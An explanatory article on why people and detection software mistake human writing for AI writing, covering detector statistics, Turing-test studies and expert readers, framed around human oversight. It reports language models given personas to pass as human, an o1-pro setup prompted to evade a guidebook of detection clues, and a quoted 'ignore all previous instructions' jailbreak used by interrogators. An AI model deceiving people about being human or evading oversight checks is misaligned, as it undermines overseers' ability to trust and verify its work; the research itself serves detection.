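# Why people take human writing for machine writing, and what the mistake costs oversight

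## How a text is judged human or machine, and what a wrong verdict means

Since chatbots such as ChatGPT came into general use in late 2022, readers have had to consider whether a machine wrote what they are reading. Sometimes they mistake human writing for machine writing. Teachers do this with essays and editors with manuscripts, and commercial detection software makes the same error. Chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict the next word from an enormous stock of text, most of it written by people, so their prose is much like ordinary human prose. Telling the two apart is therefore a matter of probability, and people have to act on uncertain judgments when they mark, publish or punish.

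An instructor pastes a student's essay into a detector, a program that scores or labels a text as human-written or machine-made, and gets the result "98% AI-generated". Schnell (2026) starts from this scene in *Who Wrote This?*, a paper on the mathematics of detection, and asks what the figure measures. Most people would read it as the probability that a model wrote the essay. It could also be the share of sentences that look machine-made, the essay's rank in a reference collection, or a raw score that the software has rescaled to run from 0 to 100.

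Turnitin, a company whose software checks student work, gives teachers a percentage for AI writing. Its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* defines this as the amount of qualifying text that probably came from a language model. Only long-form prose qualifies, according to Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection*, so the figure need not be a share of the whole submission. A score of 98% would mean that the software classified nearly all the prose it could assess as probably machine-written, not that the software is 98% likely to be right. For scores from 1% to 19%, the teacher sees only an asterisk, which Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?* attributes to the risk of false alarms.

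### Resemblance, origin and authorship

The instructor is likely to treat three questions as one: whether the essay resembles machine writing, whether a machine produced it, and whether this student wrote it.

A detector measures how closely a text resembles machine writing, but the instructor wants to know its provenance, meaning who or what produced its ideas and wording. Although resemblance is some evidence of provenance, a student who writes tidy, conventional paragraphs may sound like a machine without ever having used one. Human origin doesn't settle authorship either, since a friend may have written the essay. And a student can be the author in every ordinary sense and still have broken a rule against grammar tools. Schnell treats the path from "this looks like machine text" to "this student broke the rules" as a series of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence.

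The question of whether a machine wrote an essay often has no yes-or-no answer. One writer drafts alone and has a model correct the grammar, another writes every sentence from a model's outline, and a third supplies the argument, gets a draft back and reworks it paragraph by paragraph. Much of this is AI-assisted text, in which a model edits or rewords a person's ideas or draft. People who build or test a detector must label every such text, and their rule may differ from the instructor's. Schnell's paper would be hard to label because GPT-5.6 Pro proposed structures and drafted portions of it, and Schnell then rewrote most of the sections. The published version includes an account of who did what.

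### Two kinds of error

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as machine-made, a judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a human-written text that the judge calls machine-made, and a false negative, or miss, is a machine-made text that the judge calls human-written.

Sensitivity is the share of machine-made texts that the judge calls machine-made. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge calls machine-made. Each rate covers only one group. A program that flagged every text would have 100% sensitivity and a 100% false-positive rate.

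Most detectors compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Setting the threshold to flag fewer human texts means missing more machine texts. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, tested their company's product against two rivals on 1,976 documents. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24% of the human texts, while GPTZero wrongly flagged about 2% but missed 10.02% of the machine texts. These are a competitor's figures for old versions, but they show how two products with middling error rates can harm different people. To compare detectors fairly, Emi and Spero set each product's threshold, where it had one, to flag 1% of human texts, then measured how much machine text the detector caught.

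### Four kinds of judge

Readers judge a text by their idea of how machines write. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues showed more than 3,800 people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a GPT model, and asked them to pick out the human or the machine. With GPT-4, people relied mostly on length, taking the longer answer for the machine's. This worked because GPT-4's answers tended to be longer. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length, but punctuation and the lack of typing errors still distinguished them, and a simple statistical model using such features sorted the pairs with 92.5% accuracy. People gave these features little weight and did worse than they had with GPT-4. Confidence is also a poor guide. In the experiment behind *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers began with wrong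 ideas about how stiff and how readable machine prose would be, and those who received no feedback made most of their errors when they felt surest.

A perplexity-based detector asks how surprising the words are to a language model. Compare "He locked the door and put the key in his pocket" with "He locked the door and put the key in his soup". A model that has read the first ten words expects "pocket" and does not expect "soup". Perplexity averages this surprise over the whole text: if the model gives the N words probabilities p₁ to p_N, each in the light of the words before it, then

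perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gives every word in a text a one-in-four chance, the text has a perplexity of 4. If it gives "pocket" a probability of one half and "soup" one in 20,000, using "soup" instead of "pocket" more than doubles the perplexity of the sentence. Machine prose tends to have low perplexity because models usually pick probable words, and the detector treats low perplexity as a sign of machine writing.

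People also write predictable prose, especially in a second language or a technical field, and early detectors flagged many essays by non-native English writers partly for this reason. Language models can also predict well-known texts, such as the Declaration of Independence, because those texts were in their training data. Emi and Spero give this as a reason for abandoning the method. It may also explain a case in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The science blogger Janelle Shane tested a passage from her 2019 book, and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it.

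A trained classifier learns the difference from labelled examples, with no built-in rule about surprise. Pangram's developers began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine text was common. They had language models write counterparts to some of these on the same subject and in the same form, so that the classifier could not rely on topic alone. To reduce false positives, they then ran the trained classifier over the larger pool of human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged, had models write counterparts to those, and trained it again. The classifier is less reliable on text unlike anything in its training set. When trained without any email, it wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. After training on most of that collection, it made no errors on a test set of 1,000.

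The last kind of judge is a general language model asked for its opinion, and the results have been erratic. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) includes a test in which GPT-4 labelled about 95% of human-written texts as machine-made. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found the opposite bias in four commercial models, which labelled at most 16% of machine-made short German chat messages as AI, although two of the four had written them. Laubrock also tested six open models. Simple classifiers that read these models' internal states separated human from machine texts well, so the models held the relevant information, but their answers did not separate the texts well and often ranked them the wrong way round.

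Newer models do better on longer passages. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models judge 1,000 human texts and 15,000 machine texts, most of the latter 150 to 300 words long. Average accuracy was 52%, close to chance, for models from 2023 and early 2024, and about 94% for models from 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 99.2%, though some models from the same period scored well below that. OpenAI still warns in *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that ChatGPT cannot reliably tell whether it wrote a text and that its answers are not evidence of authorship. That warning is still good advice for a teacher checking one essay with whichever chatbot is available.

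### From a flag to a probability

Error rates describe what a detector does when the source is already known. The instructor has the reverse problem: the flag is known and the source is not. Bayes' theorem connects the two. Write s for sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, which is the share of machine-made texts in the collection. Then

P(machine-made, given a flag) = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

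This is the positive predictive value, the probability that a flagged text is machine-made. The fraction divides the correct flags by all flags.

Schnell works an example with a detector that has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-made, the detector flags 95 of those 100, along with 495 of the 9,900 human essays. Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is about 16%, and an instructor who treated every flag as proof would accuse about five honest students for each guilty one. If half the essays are machine-made, the same detector flags 4,750 machine essays and 250 human ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 95%.

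For 95% of flagged essays to be machine-made in a class where only 1% of all essays are, a detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05%, or one human essay in 2,000. This is why a detector's maker should care so much about even small fractions of a percent. Even at that rate, some doubt would remain about any one essay, since a person could have written almost any ordinary passage that a model could.

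In practice, the instructor doesn't know the base rate. It is higher among essays that already look wrong for another reason, such as an invented source, than in the class as a whole. Tidy prose doesn't count as a separate reason, because the detector may already be reacting to it, and counting it twice makes the case look stronger than it is.

An honest student's risk of being flagged does not depend on how many classmates cheat. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector flags one honest essay in twenty. Over ten essays, the chance of at least one flag is 40% if the errors are independent, but they may well not be. If the detector reacts to a student's habitual style, the same few students will receive most of the false flags.

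### Discriminating better, or merely suspecting more

People who worry about machine text can respond by learning to recognise it or by calling text machine-made on weaker evidence. Either way they identify more machine text, so a test that counts only how much they identify won't show which they did.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates them. It supposes that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence for "machine", and that the judge says "machine" whenever the evidence passes a bar. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from machine texts and from human texts, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the bar. Both follow from the two error rates:

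d′ = z(s) − z(f) and c = −½ [z(s) + z(f)],

where z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero is guessing, and a negative c means a judge who is quick to say "machine". (Psychologists often call d′ "sensitivity" too, although it is a different quantity from the share of machine texts caught.)

Three imaginary readers show the effect. The last column assumes that one text in ten is machine-made.

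| Reader | d′ | c | Machine texts caught | Human texts accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 20% |
| More suspicious | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Better at discriminating | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 37% |

The suspicious reader and the discriminating reader catch exactly the same share of machine text. One of them accuses half of all human writers.

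Research on fake news has already been through this confusion. Bad News is a browser game that teaches players the tricks of misinformation, and early evaluations counted it a success because players trusted false headlines less afterwards. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a re-analysis of the available data in which, with two exceptions, players had grown more doubtful of headlines in general and no better at telling true from false. They then took up one of the exceptions, a study in India, and ran a version with 150 Indian participants in which half saw the two sets of headlines in the opposite order. The improvement disappeared. (So, in this sample, did the extra doubt.)

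Training can improve people's ability to tell AI-generated material from real material. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts' d′, a measure of this ability, rose by 0.36 after a session on AI-generated images. Their criterion, a measure of bias towards one answer, did not change significantly. The study used images, but the same test applies to writing.

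Software users also affect how readily a text is judged machine-written, often without noticing. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a very low false-positive rate when only the "AI" label counted, but the rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" and low-confidence results counted too. An admissions officer who treats mixed cases as AI to be safe can therefore raise the false-positive rate without changing the software.

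Among the models that Yuan and colleagues tested, the share of machine texts caught rose from under a fifth in the oldest generation to somewhat over half in the next. But the false-positive rate also rose, from 13.0% to 36.5%, so a good part of the gain came from a greater tendency to label any text as machine-written. The 2026 models were better at telling the two apart, catching around nine in ten machine texts and wrongly flagging 3.6% of the human ones.

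### What oversight needs from the verdict

Human oversight means people checking what AI systems and other people submit, with the power to accept, correct or stop it. Instructors do this when they mark essays, and editors when they read submissions. They need to know where a text came from because that determines what it is evidence of. An essay shows what a student understands only if the student did the thinking. A named expert can answer questions about a report and take the blame if it is wrong, while a fluent page from a model may not have been checked by anyone. An overseer who is mistaken about the source will find it hard to calibrate trust, which means trusting a source as much as its reliability warrants.

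When a check misses machine writing, unchecked machine work gets through under a person's name. False positives make the overseer discount sound work, and they also change how people write. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it, though the client said the decision came down to experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and sometimes drops commas on purpose. If enough writers do the same, the clues that readers and detectors rely on will become less useful. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, would limit the consequences by letting editors turn a story down but not accuse its author.

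Turnitin tells teachers to treat its score as a single data point and to weigh it against what they know of the student. This protects against the detector's errors only if teachers can judge the essay independently of the score. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, tested this with 214 university teachers, who all marked the same Chinese course paper after seeing one of four versions of a fictitious detection report. The paper averaged 73 out of 100 when the report showed "7%", 61 when it showed "87%", and 52 when the "87%" report also marked four stock sentences in red. Ratings of the paper's logical structure also fell, even though the argument was the same.

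Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output, caused the drop in marks. The experiment used one paper and two extreme percentages, and few of the teachers had ever used a detector, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary marking. Even a smaller drop would be worrying, because a teacher who has already let the detector's score lower an essay's mark can't be relied on to correct that score when it is wrong.

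If an instructor marks the essay before running the detector and then talks to the student, a score such as "98%" cannot bias the evidence so easily. Schnell notes that the interrogator in Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game could always ask another question, whereas a detector has only the finished text. An instructor can ask why the student chose an example, or how the argument would change under a new assumption. Some honest students will answer badly under pressure, so the conversation can also produce false positives.

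## Experiments with ordinary readers: Turing tests, personal profiles and poems

Honest people were mistaken for machines under this kind of questioning long before ChatGPT. In 2003 the University of Surrey hosted the Loebner Prize, a contest modelled on Turing's imitation game, in which judges exchanged typed messages with hidden partners and rated how human each one seemed. Two of the partners, a woman and a man, were people, called "confederates" in the contest. Two judges gave the woman a score of 1.00, meaning "definitely a machine", and two gave the man the same score. One of these judges gave it to both. Researchers call this mistake the confederate effect. Its opposite, the ELIZA effect, is the tendency to see more intelligence in a simple program than it has, and is named after a 1960s chatbot.

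Judges again mistook people for machines on 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, in tests at Bletchley Park in England. In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah print full transcripts of such conversations and examine what misled the judge in each. They conclude that some lines of questioning may mislead an interrogator, so the person answering is not necessarily at fault. Since they chose the transcripts to illustrate the mistake, the transcripts can't show how common it is.

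### People who lose to a program

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) measured how often people mistake a human for a machine in conversation. (An earlier version, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), reported the main results.) In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with two witnesses, one a person and one a program. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. Each witness's task was to be picked. The players were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some of the language models received little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used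 slang.

An interrogator who picks the program as the human also judges the person to be the machine, which is a false positive. The program's win rate therefore equals the false-positive rate among the people who played against it.

| Program | People judged to be the machine, 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
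| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

In all 1,023 five-minute games, interrogators took the person for the machine 479 times (47%). Jones and Bergen ran longer games with 205 new participants, in case five minutes had been too short. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages, but when the person was up against either of the two language models, interrogators still took the person for the machine more often than not.

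Interrogators compared two witnesses, so a person who would have seemed perfectly human alone could still seem the less human of the pair. The 73% rate therefore does not mean that interrogators found people robotic. It also can't reflect a bias towards answering "machine", because each game produces exactly one verdict of each kind.

Jones and Bergen attribute the result to interrogators' expectations about how people and machines chat. A program can pass as human by meeting their expectations of people or by defying their expectations of machines. For example, some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, but the human witnesses had no instructions about what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had received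 the same instructions.

Most interrogators made small talk. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and when they explained a verdict, they most often cited style, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed. Their verdicts were more often right when they cited something a witness didn't know. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won because they made mistakes as a person would. A well-informed human who types carefully would seem to be at a disadvantage in this game.

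The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. Few did so, and those who did may have been more skilful players anyway. Knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference in these tests, but readers who use language models every day are much better than others at judging finished prose.

A reader of finished text can't try any of these tricks. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, gave 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test to 109 undergraduates, who each judged 50. In that test each interrogator had faced a single witness, so the students could call every witness human or every witness a machine if they wished. They were right 48.6% of the time, against 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. (The two groups came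 from different populations, which may account for some of the gap.)

The students took 41.8% of the real people for AI, even though they leaned towards answering "human". They took the best GPT-4 witness for AI only 22% of the time. Half the transcripts came from human witnesses, so an overall accuracy of 48.6% implies that the students correctly identified about 39% of the programs and answered "human" in roughly three verdicts out of five.

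Many interrogators first treated formality or correct grammar as a sign of AI, then switched to looking for misplaced slang and excessive informality, which suited witnesses instructed to sound casual. Their accuracy rose slightly over the session, even though nobody told them which answers were right. But interrogators using the later method would also mistake a person who uses slang clumsily for an AI, which they would not have done with the earlier one.

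### Profiles and misleading cues

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) give the fullest account of how readers misjudge whether a person or a machine wrote a text, in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants, using short online profiles in which people describe themselves. The human-written profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the hiring site Guru. The researchers generated the others with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two models older than ChatGPT, which they trained further on real profiles from the same sites. In the three main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them machine-generated, and rated each on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

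Accuracy was between 50% and 52% in all three settings. Offering a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of twelve dating profiles right made no difference to accuracy. On the freelance profiles, half the participants learned after every answer whether it was correct, and they did no better than the rest.

That last result conflicts with *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, in which Czech readers improved with feedback. The Czech readers compared two texts at a time, and the machine texts came from GPT-4o, which had not been specially trained to imitate the human ones. Twelve short profiles may also be too few to learn from. An earlier attempt to train people to spot GPT-3's writing raised their accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

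Participants in the profile experiments agreed slightly more often than they would have by guessing, so they must have shared some ideas about what machine writing looks like. To identify these ideas, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain their judgments. People often don't know why they decided as they did, so the researchers then checked the explanations against the judgments. They measured about 180 features of the texts by computer and paid 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. One statistical model related these features to the readers' suspicions, and another related them to whether a person or a machine had written the profile.

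| Feature of the profile | Odds that a reader suspected AI | Odds that it really was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | up 11% | up 23% |
| Repetition | up 8% | up 47% |
| Grammatical problems | up 5% | down 15% |
| Rare pairs of words | up 4% | down 33% |
| Long words | up 3% | down 22% |
| Contractions | down 5% | up 13% |
| First-person pronouns | down 8% | no clear relation |
| Family words | down 9% | no clear relation |

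Nonsense and repetition were valid signs of AI writing. Grammatical problems, unusual phrasing and long words also made readers suspect AI, but these were more common in human writing than in the models' output. Readers took the word "I" and mentions of family in a profile as signs of a human writer, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used both.

In their explanations, some participants took a grammatical error as a sign of a poor AI, and others took it as a sign of a fallible human. A rule that classified a profile as machine-made when at least a third of its raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Readers would therefore have done better to look only for those faults than to rely on their general impression.

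A model built on these cues predicted a reader's verdict correctly 57.6% of the time, not far above a coin toss, and left most of the disagreement between readers unexplained. But even a weak influence on each reader can be exploited across many readers. In the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated a large number of profiles, used statistical models to predict which ones readers would take for human, and drew from the top fifth. Readers rated 65.7% of these as human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written and 51.6% of the ordinary machine ones.

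One of the selected freelance profiles described a mother of three and grandmother of two in Iowa who loved to tell stories and make people smile. A real profile from the same site listed 19 years in journalism and a series of interviews with power company executives. The real profile uses longer words and doesn't mention family, so a reader relying on the cues in the table would tend to find it more suspicious.

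The 51.7% also gives a rough false-positive rate. Participants did not rate the other 48.3% of human profiles as human, but that figure includes "not sure" answers, which Jakesch and colleagues counted as suspicion. Participants therefore judged fewer than 48.3% of the human profiles to be AI.

### Poems that were too difficult to be human

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether readers could tell human poems from machine-written ones. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, each of 1,634 people read five poems by a famous poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or T. S. Eliot, and five that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in that poet's style. Readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a separate experiment, readers rated the machine's poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

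With equal numbers of human and machine poems, accuracy is the average of the share of machine poems and the share of human poems that readers identified correctly. An accuracy of 46.6% therefore means that readers called human poems machine-made about 7 percentage points more often than they did machine poems. The features they took as signs of machine writing were, on balance, more typical of the human poems. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether readers answered "machine" too often overall.

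Porter and Machery think that sign was difficulty. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* reports their suggestion that the machine's poems were simpler and easier for non-experts to follow, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by AI. This fits the evidence from the profiles. Nonsense had been a fair clue to the writing of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but ChatGPT-3.5 rarely wrote nonsense, so a reader who still relied on that clue would instead take Eliot's poems for machine writing.

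The explanation is an interpretation of the ratings, and it concerns readers with no special knowledge of poetry. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, judged ChatGPT's work much more harshly in a reply titled *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Porter and Machery had also asked ChatGPT to imitate the poets, which made its verse harder to spot than what a chatbot writes by default.

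### The studies of 2026

Recent studies of untrained readers sometimes test older models. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of short news items. They used one slider to say whether a person or a machine had written each item and another to say whether the news was legitimate or fake. The average ratings of human and machine items were almost the same. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and included some small ones that anyone can download. Readers found none easier to spot than the others.

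Loth and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell human writing from machine writing, but their experiment is weak evidence about people mistaking human writing for machine writing. They mainly wanted to compare models, so about 98% of the items were machine-made. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, fewer than 50 were about human writing.

In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) used 500 texts, half of them written by humans, across ten genres. Their 214 participants were right in about 59% of 7,943 judgments, better than chance but well below the 88% that two automatic detectors reached on the same collection. Factual and clearly structured genres were easier to judge. Practice within the study made almost no difference.

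If half the judgments concerned human texts, an accuracy of 59% means that the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to 82%. Participants leaned slightly towards "human", so misses make up more than half of that total and the false-positive rate is somewhat below 41%.

In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 33 readers judged abstracts of research papers. They were more specialised than ordinary readers, as they had some training in statistics or computing and most had submitted or reviewed papers on machine learning. Each abstract was the original from before ChatGPT's release, a version edited by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, or one that the model had written from the full paper. Readers chose among the same three answers.

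Of 32 human abstracts, the readers called 14 human-written, 15 human-written with a model's edits, and 3 wholly machine-generated. The false-positive rate is 9% if only "wholly machine-generated" counts as a mistake, and 56% if "human-written with a model's edits" counts too. The readers also rarely recognised machine-generated abstracts, labelling only 3 of 33 correctly and taking 20 for purely human work.

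When these readers took human writing for a model's, their reasons resembled those in the poetry study. One reader blamed a model for needlessly complicated phrases that a person had written. Another suspected a model because an abstract written by a person gave no results. A third first thought the author was not a native English speaker, then decided that the structure pointed to a language model.

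In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators averaged 87.6% over 16 collections of text in nine languages, well above the near-chance results of other studies. The researchers were looking for the upper limit of human ability, so the result is a poor guide to how the average reader would do. It does show that the machine texts contained clues a person could find, including a lack of concrete detail and cultural nuance.

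In Lancaster University's live pilot study, *Turing text editions*, participants chatted with a stranger on an invented dating app. As of July 2026, they had identified 17 of 18 AI partners. The conversations between two people were still unfinished, so the study had no false-positive rate yet. The Lancaster researchers warn that people who are good at catching bots may also mistake many humans for bots.

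### Whether readers lean towards "machine"

The confederate effect can suggest that people are generally too quick to take humans for machines. Testing this requires separate error rates for human and machine texts, which a few more studies supply. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts resembling German academic theses. They recognised 64% of the human excerpts and 57% of the machine ones. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* had readers judge 160 answers by eye doctors and 160 by chatbots. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* included 30 human texts and 30 that AI had written from scratch, and let raters answer that a text was a mixture.

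The last column below shows the share of all verdicts that would be "machine" if half the texts were machine-made. A reader who favored neither verdict would score 50%.

| Readers and material | Human texts judged machine-made | Machine texts caught | "Machine" verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of retina answers | 4% | 70% | 37% |
| Students reading chat transcripts (Rathi and colleagues) | 42% | 39% | 40% |
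| Lecturers reading thesis excerpts | 36% | 57% | 47% |
| Readers of profiles, "not sure" counted as suspicion (Jakesch and colleagues) | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Raters in *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, "mixture" left out | 72% | 23% | 48% |
| Readers of abstracts, any suspicion of a model counted (Akpinar and colleagues) | 56% | 53% | 55% |

Only the readers of abstracts said "machine" more than half the time, and with 98 verdicts in all, the small excess could easily be chance. Most of the other groups leaned slightly towards "human". Jakesch and colleagues compare this to people's default assumption that others are telling the truth. These experiments do not support the idea of a general bias towards "machine".

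These studies do show that readers can mistake many human texts for AI without being biased towards answering "machine". False-positive rates range from 4% to 72% across the studies, while the share of "machine" verdicts varies much less. The clearest case is the raters behind the 72%, who judged 13 of 18 human texts to be AI and 10 of 13 AI texts to be human, leaving out the texts they called mixtures. They gave 16 verdicts of "AI" and 15 of "human", so their criterion was almost exactly neutral. Their d′ was about −1.3, meaning that they saw a difference between the two groups but had it the wrong way round. The sample is tiny, and the rate would fall to 43% if every "mixture" verdict on a human text counted as correct. Still, advice to be less suspicious wouldn't have helped these raters much, because they needed better cues.

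The readers of retina answers had good cues and were cautious about calling an answer machine-written. When they made a mistake, they usually credited a chatbot's answer to a doctor. The study was designed to compare the quality of the answers, and chatbots that are simply answering a question may be easier to identify than a model with a persona designed to deceive.

Readers do lean towards "machine" in narrower circumstances. They do so when the question lets them suspect partial machine involvement, as with the abstracts, where readers seldom thought a model had done all the work but often thought it had done some of it. The lean also varies between people. Loth and colleagues sorted their participants into "Believers", who gave most items high ratings, and "Skeptics", who gave everything low ratings regardless of source. Tiredness may also increase the lean. After about 30 items, their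 participants became less accurate and increasingly chose "fake", although they were judging whether the news was legitimate, and a person can write fake news. Few participants got that far, since the median was 12 items.

All these readers knew that some of the writers were machines, and in most of the experiments about half were. Outside the laboratory, the share may be much lower. If one in ten theses were machine-written and the lecturers judged them as accurately as they had judged the excerpts, only about 15% of the theses they suspected would be machine-written.

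## Readers who use language models every day

Ordinary readers average close to chance at spotting machine text, but a few people are very good at it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, began with five freelancers who each read 60 newspaper and magazine articles, half of them machine-generated. Four did little better than guessing. The fifth, who edited text from language models every day, identified almost all the articles correctly.

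Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth reader. They recruited ten native English speakers who wrote or edited professionally, often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each took a short test on five articles that most of the first group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the full set of 60, where four of them scored at least 90%. Those four and the fifth reader served as the "experts" for the rest of the study. Of these five experts, two used language models daily and three weekly.

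### Five rounds of 60 articles

Each of the five rounds had 60 new articles. Thirty came from American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and most had fewer than 1,000 words. For each of these, a language model wrote a counterpart with the same title, subtitle and approximate length, so readers could not tell the two kinds apart by topic or length. The readers did not see the titles. They judged each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the clues they had used, and explained their verdict in a paragraph. Nobody told them which verdicts were wrong.

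In the first round, the experts caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. The four other readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.3 for the experts and 0.1 for the others, so the experts were far better at telling the two kinds of article apart, not merely more suspicious.

Three of the four weak readers wrote, edited or tutored for a living but had rarely or never used a language model. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots every day, though not for writing. Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but among them neither skill with prose nor daily use of a chatbot was enough on its own to make someone good at telling human writing from machine writing.

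The later rounds made the machine articles harder to spot. The table gives averages for the five experts, then the result when at least three had to agree.

| Source of the machine articles | Machine articles caught, average expert | Human articles flagged, average expert | Machine articles caught by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
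| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, with instructions to sound human | 74% | 7% | 100% |

By majority vote, the readers labeled none of the 150 human articles as machine-written. The majority's only mistake in all 300 articles was to judge an o1-pro article about the search for a hidden planet to be human. The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too little in either to make them suspicious. Of the detectors that Russell and colleagues ran on the same articles, only Pangram's was nearly as accurate.

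For the paraphrased round, GPT-4o reworded its articles sentence by sentence, which made almost no difference to how many the experts caught. For the last round, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, combined the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using it. Four of the experts still caught between 87% and 100% of the articles, but the fifth caught none. That expert had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used them freely. The same habit had already cut the expert's catch rate to 17% in the round before.

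The experts also differed in how often they mistook human writing for machine writing. Of the 150 human articles, one reader wrongly flagged 2 and another flagged 18. The reader who flagged 18 made half of those mistakes in the Claude round, had never used Claude, and relied heavily on a list of words that AI overuses. A third reader wrongly flagged 3 human articles across the first four rounds and 7 in the last. The machine articles in the last round were written to sound human, which may have made this reader doubt the real ones, but the human articles in that round were also new.

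Voting removed these mistakes because the experts looked for different things. Only one noticed that about two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles contained someone named Emily or Sarah, while another focused on whether quotations sounded natural. Together the five made 42 false accusations in 750 verdicts. If these mistakes were independent, three of the five would wrongly flag the same human article about once in 600 articles. Voting would protect a writer less if their style combined several of the suspicious features, because the experts' mistakes would no longer be independent.

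### The clues that worked, and when they failed

Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the experts' explanations by the clues they mentioned. The shares below include explanations for both right and wrong verdicts, and one explanation could mention several clues.

| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | favourite words, such as "crucial" and "vibrant" |
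| Sentence structure | 36% | "not only … but also", repeated lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | no mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | safe, predictable writing without humour |
| Quotations | 22% | speakers who all sound formal and alike |
| Clarity | 20% | too much explanation, irrelevant detail |
| Formatting | 15% | uniform headings and paragraphs of similar length |
| Conclusions | 13% | tidy, optimistic summaries |
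| Formality | 12% | few contractions, little slang |
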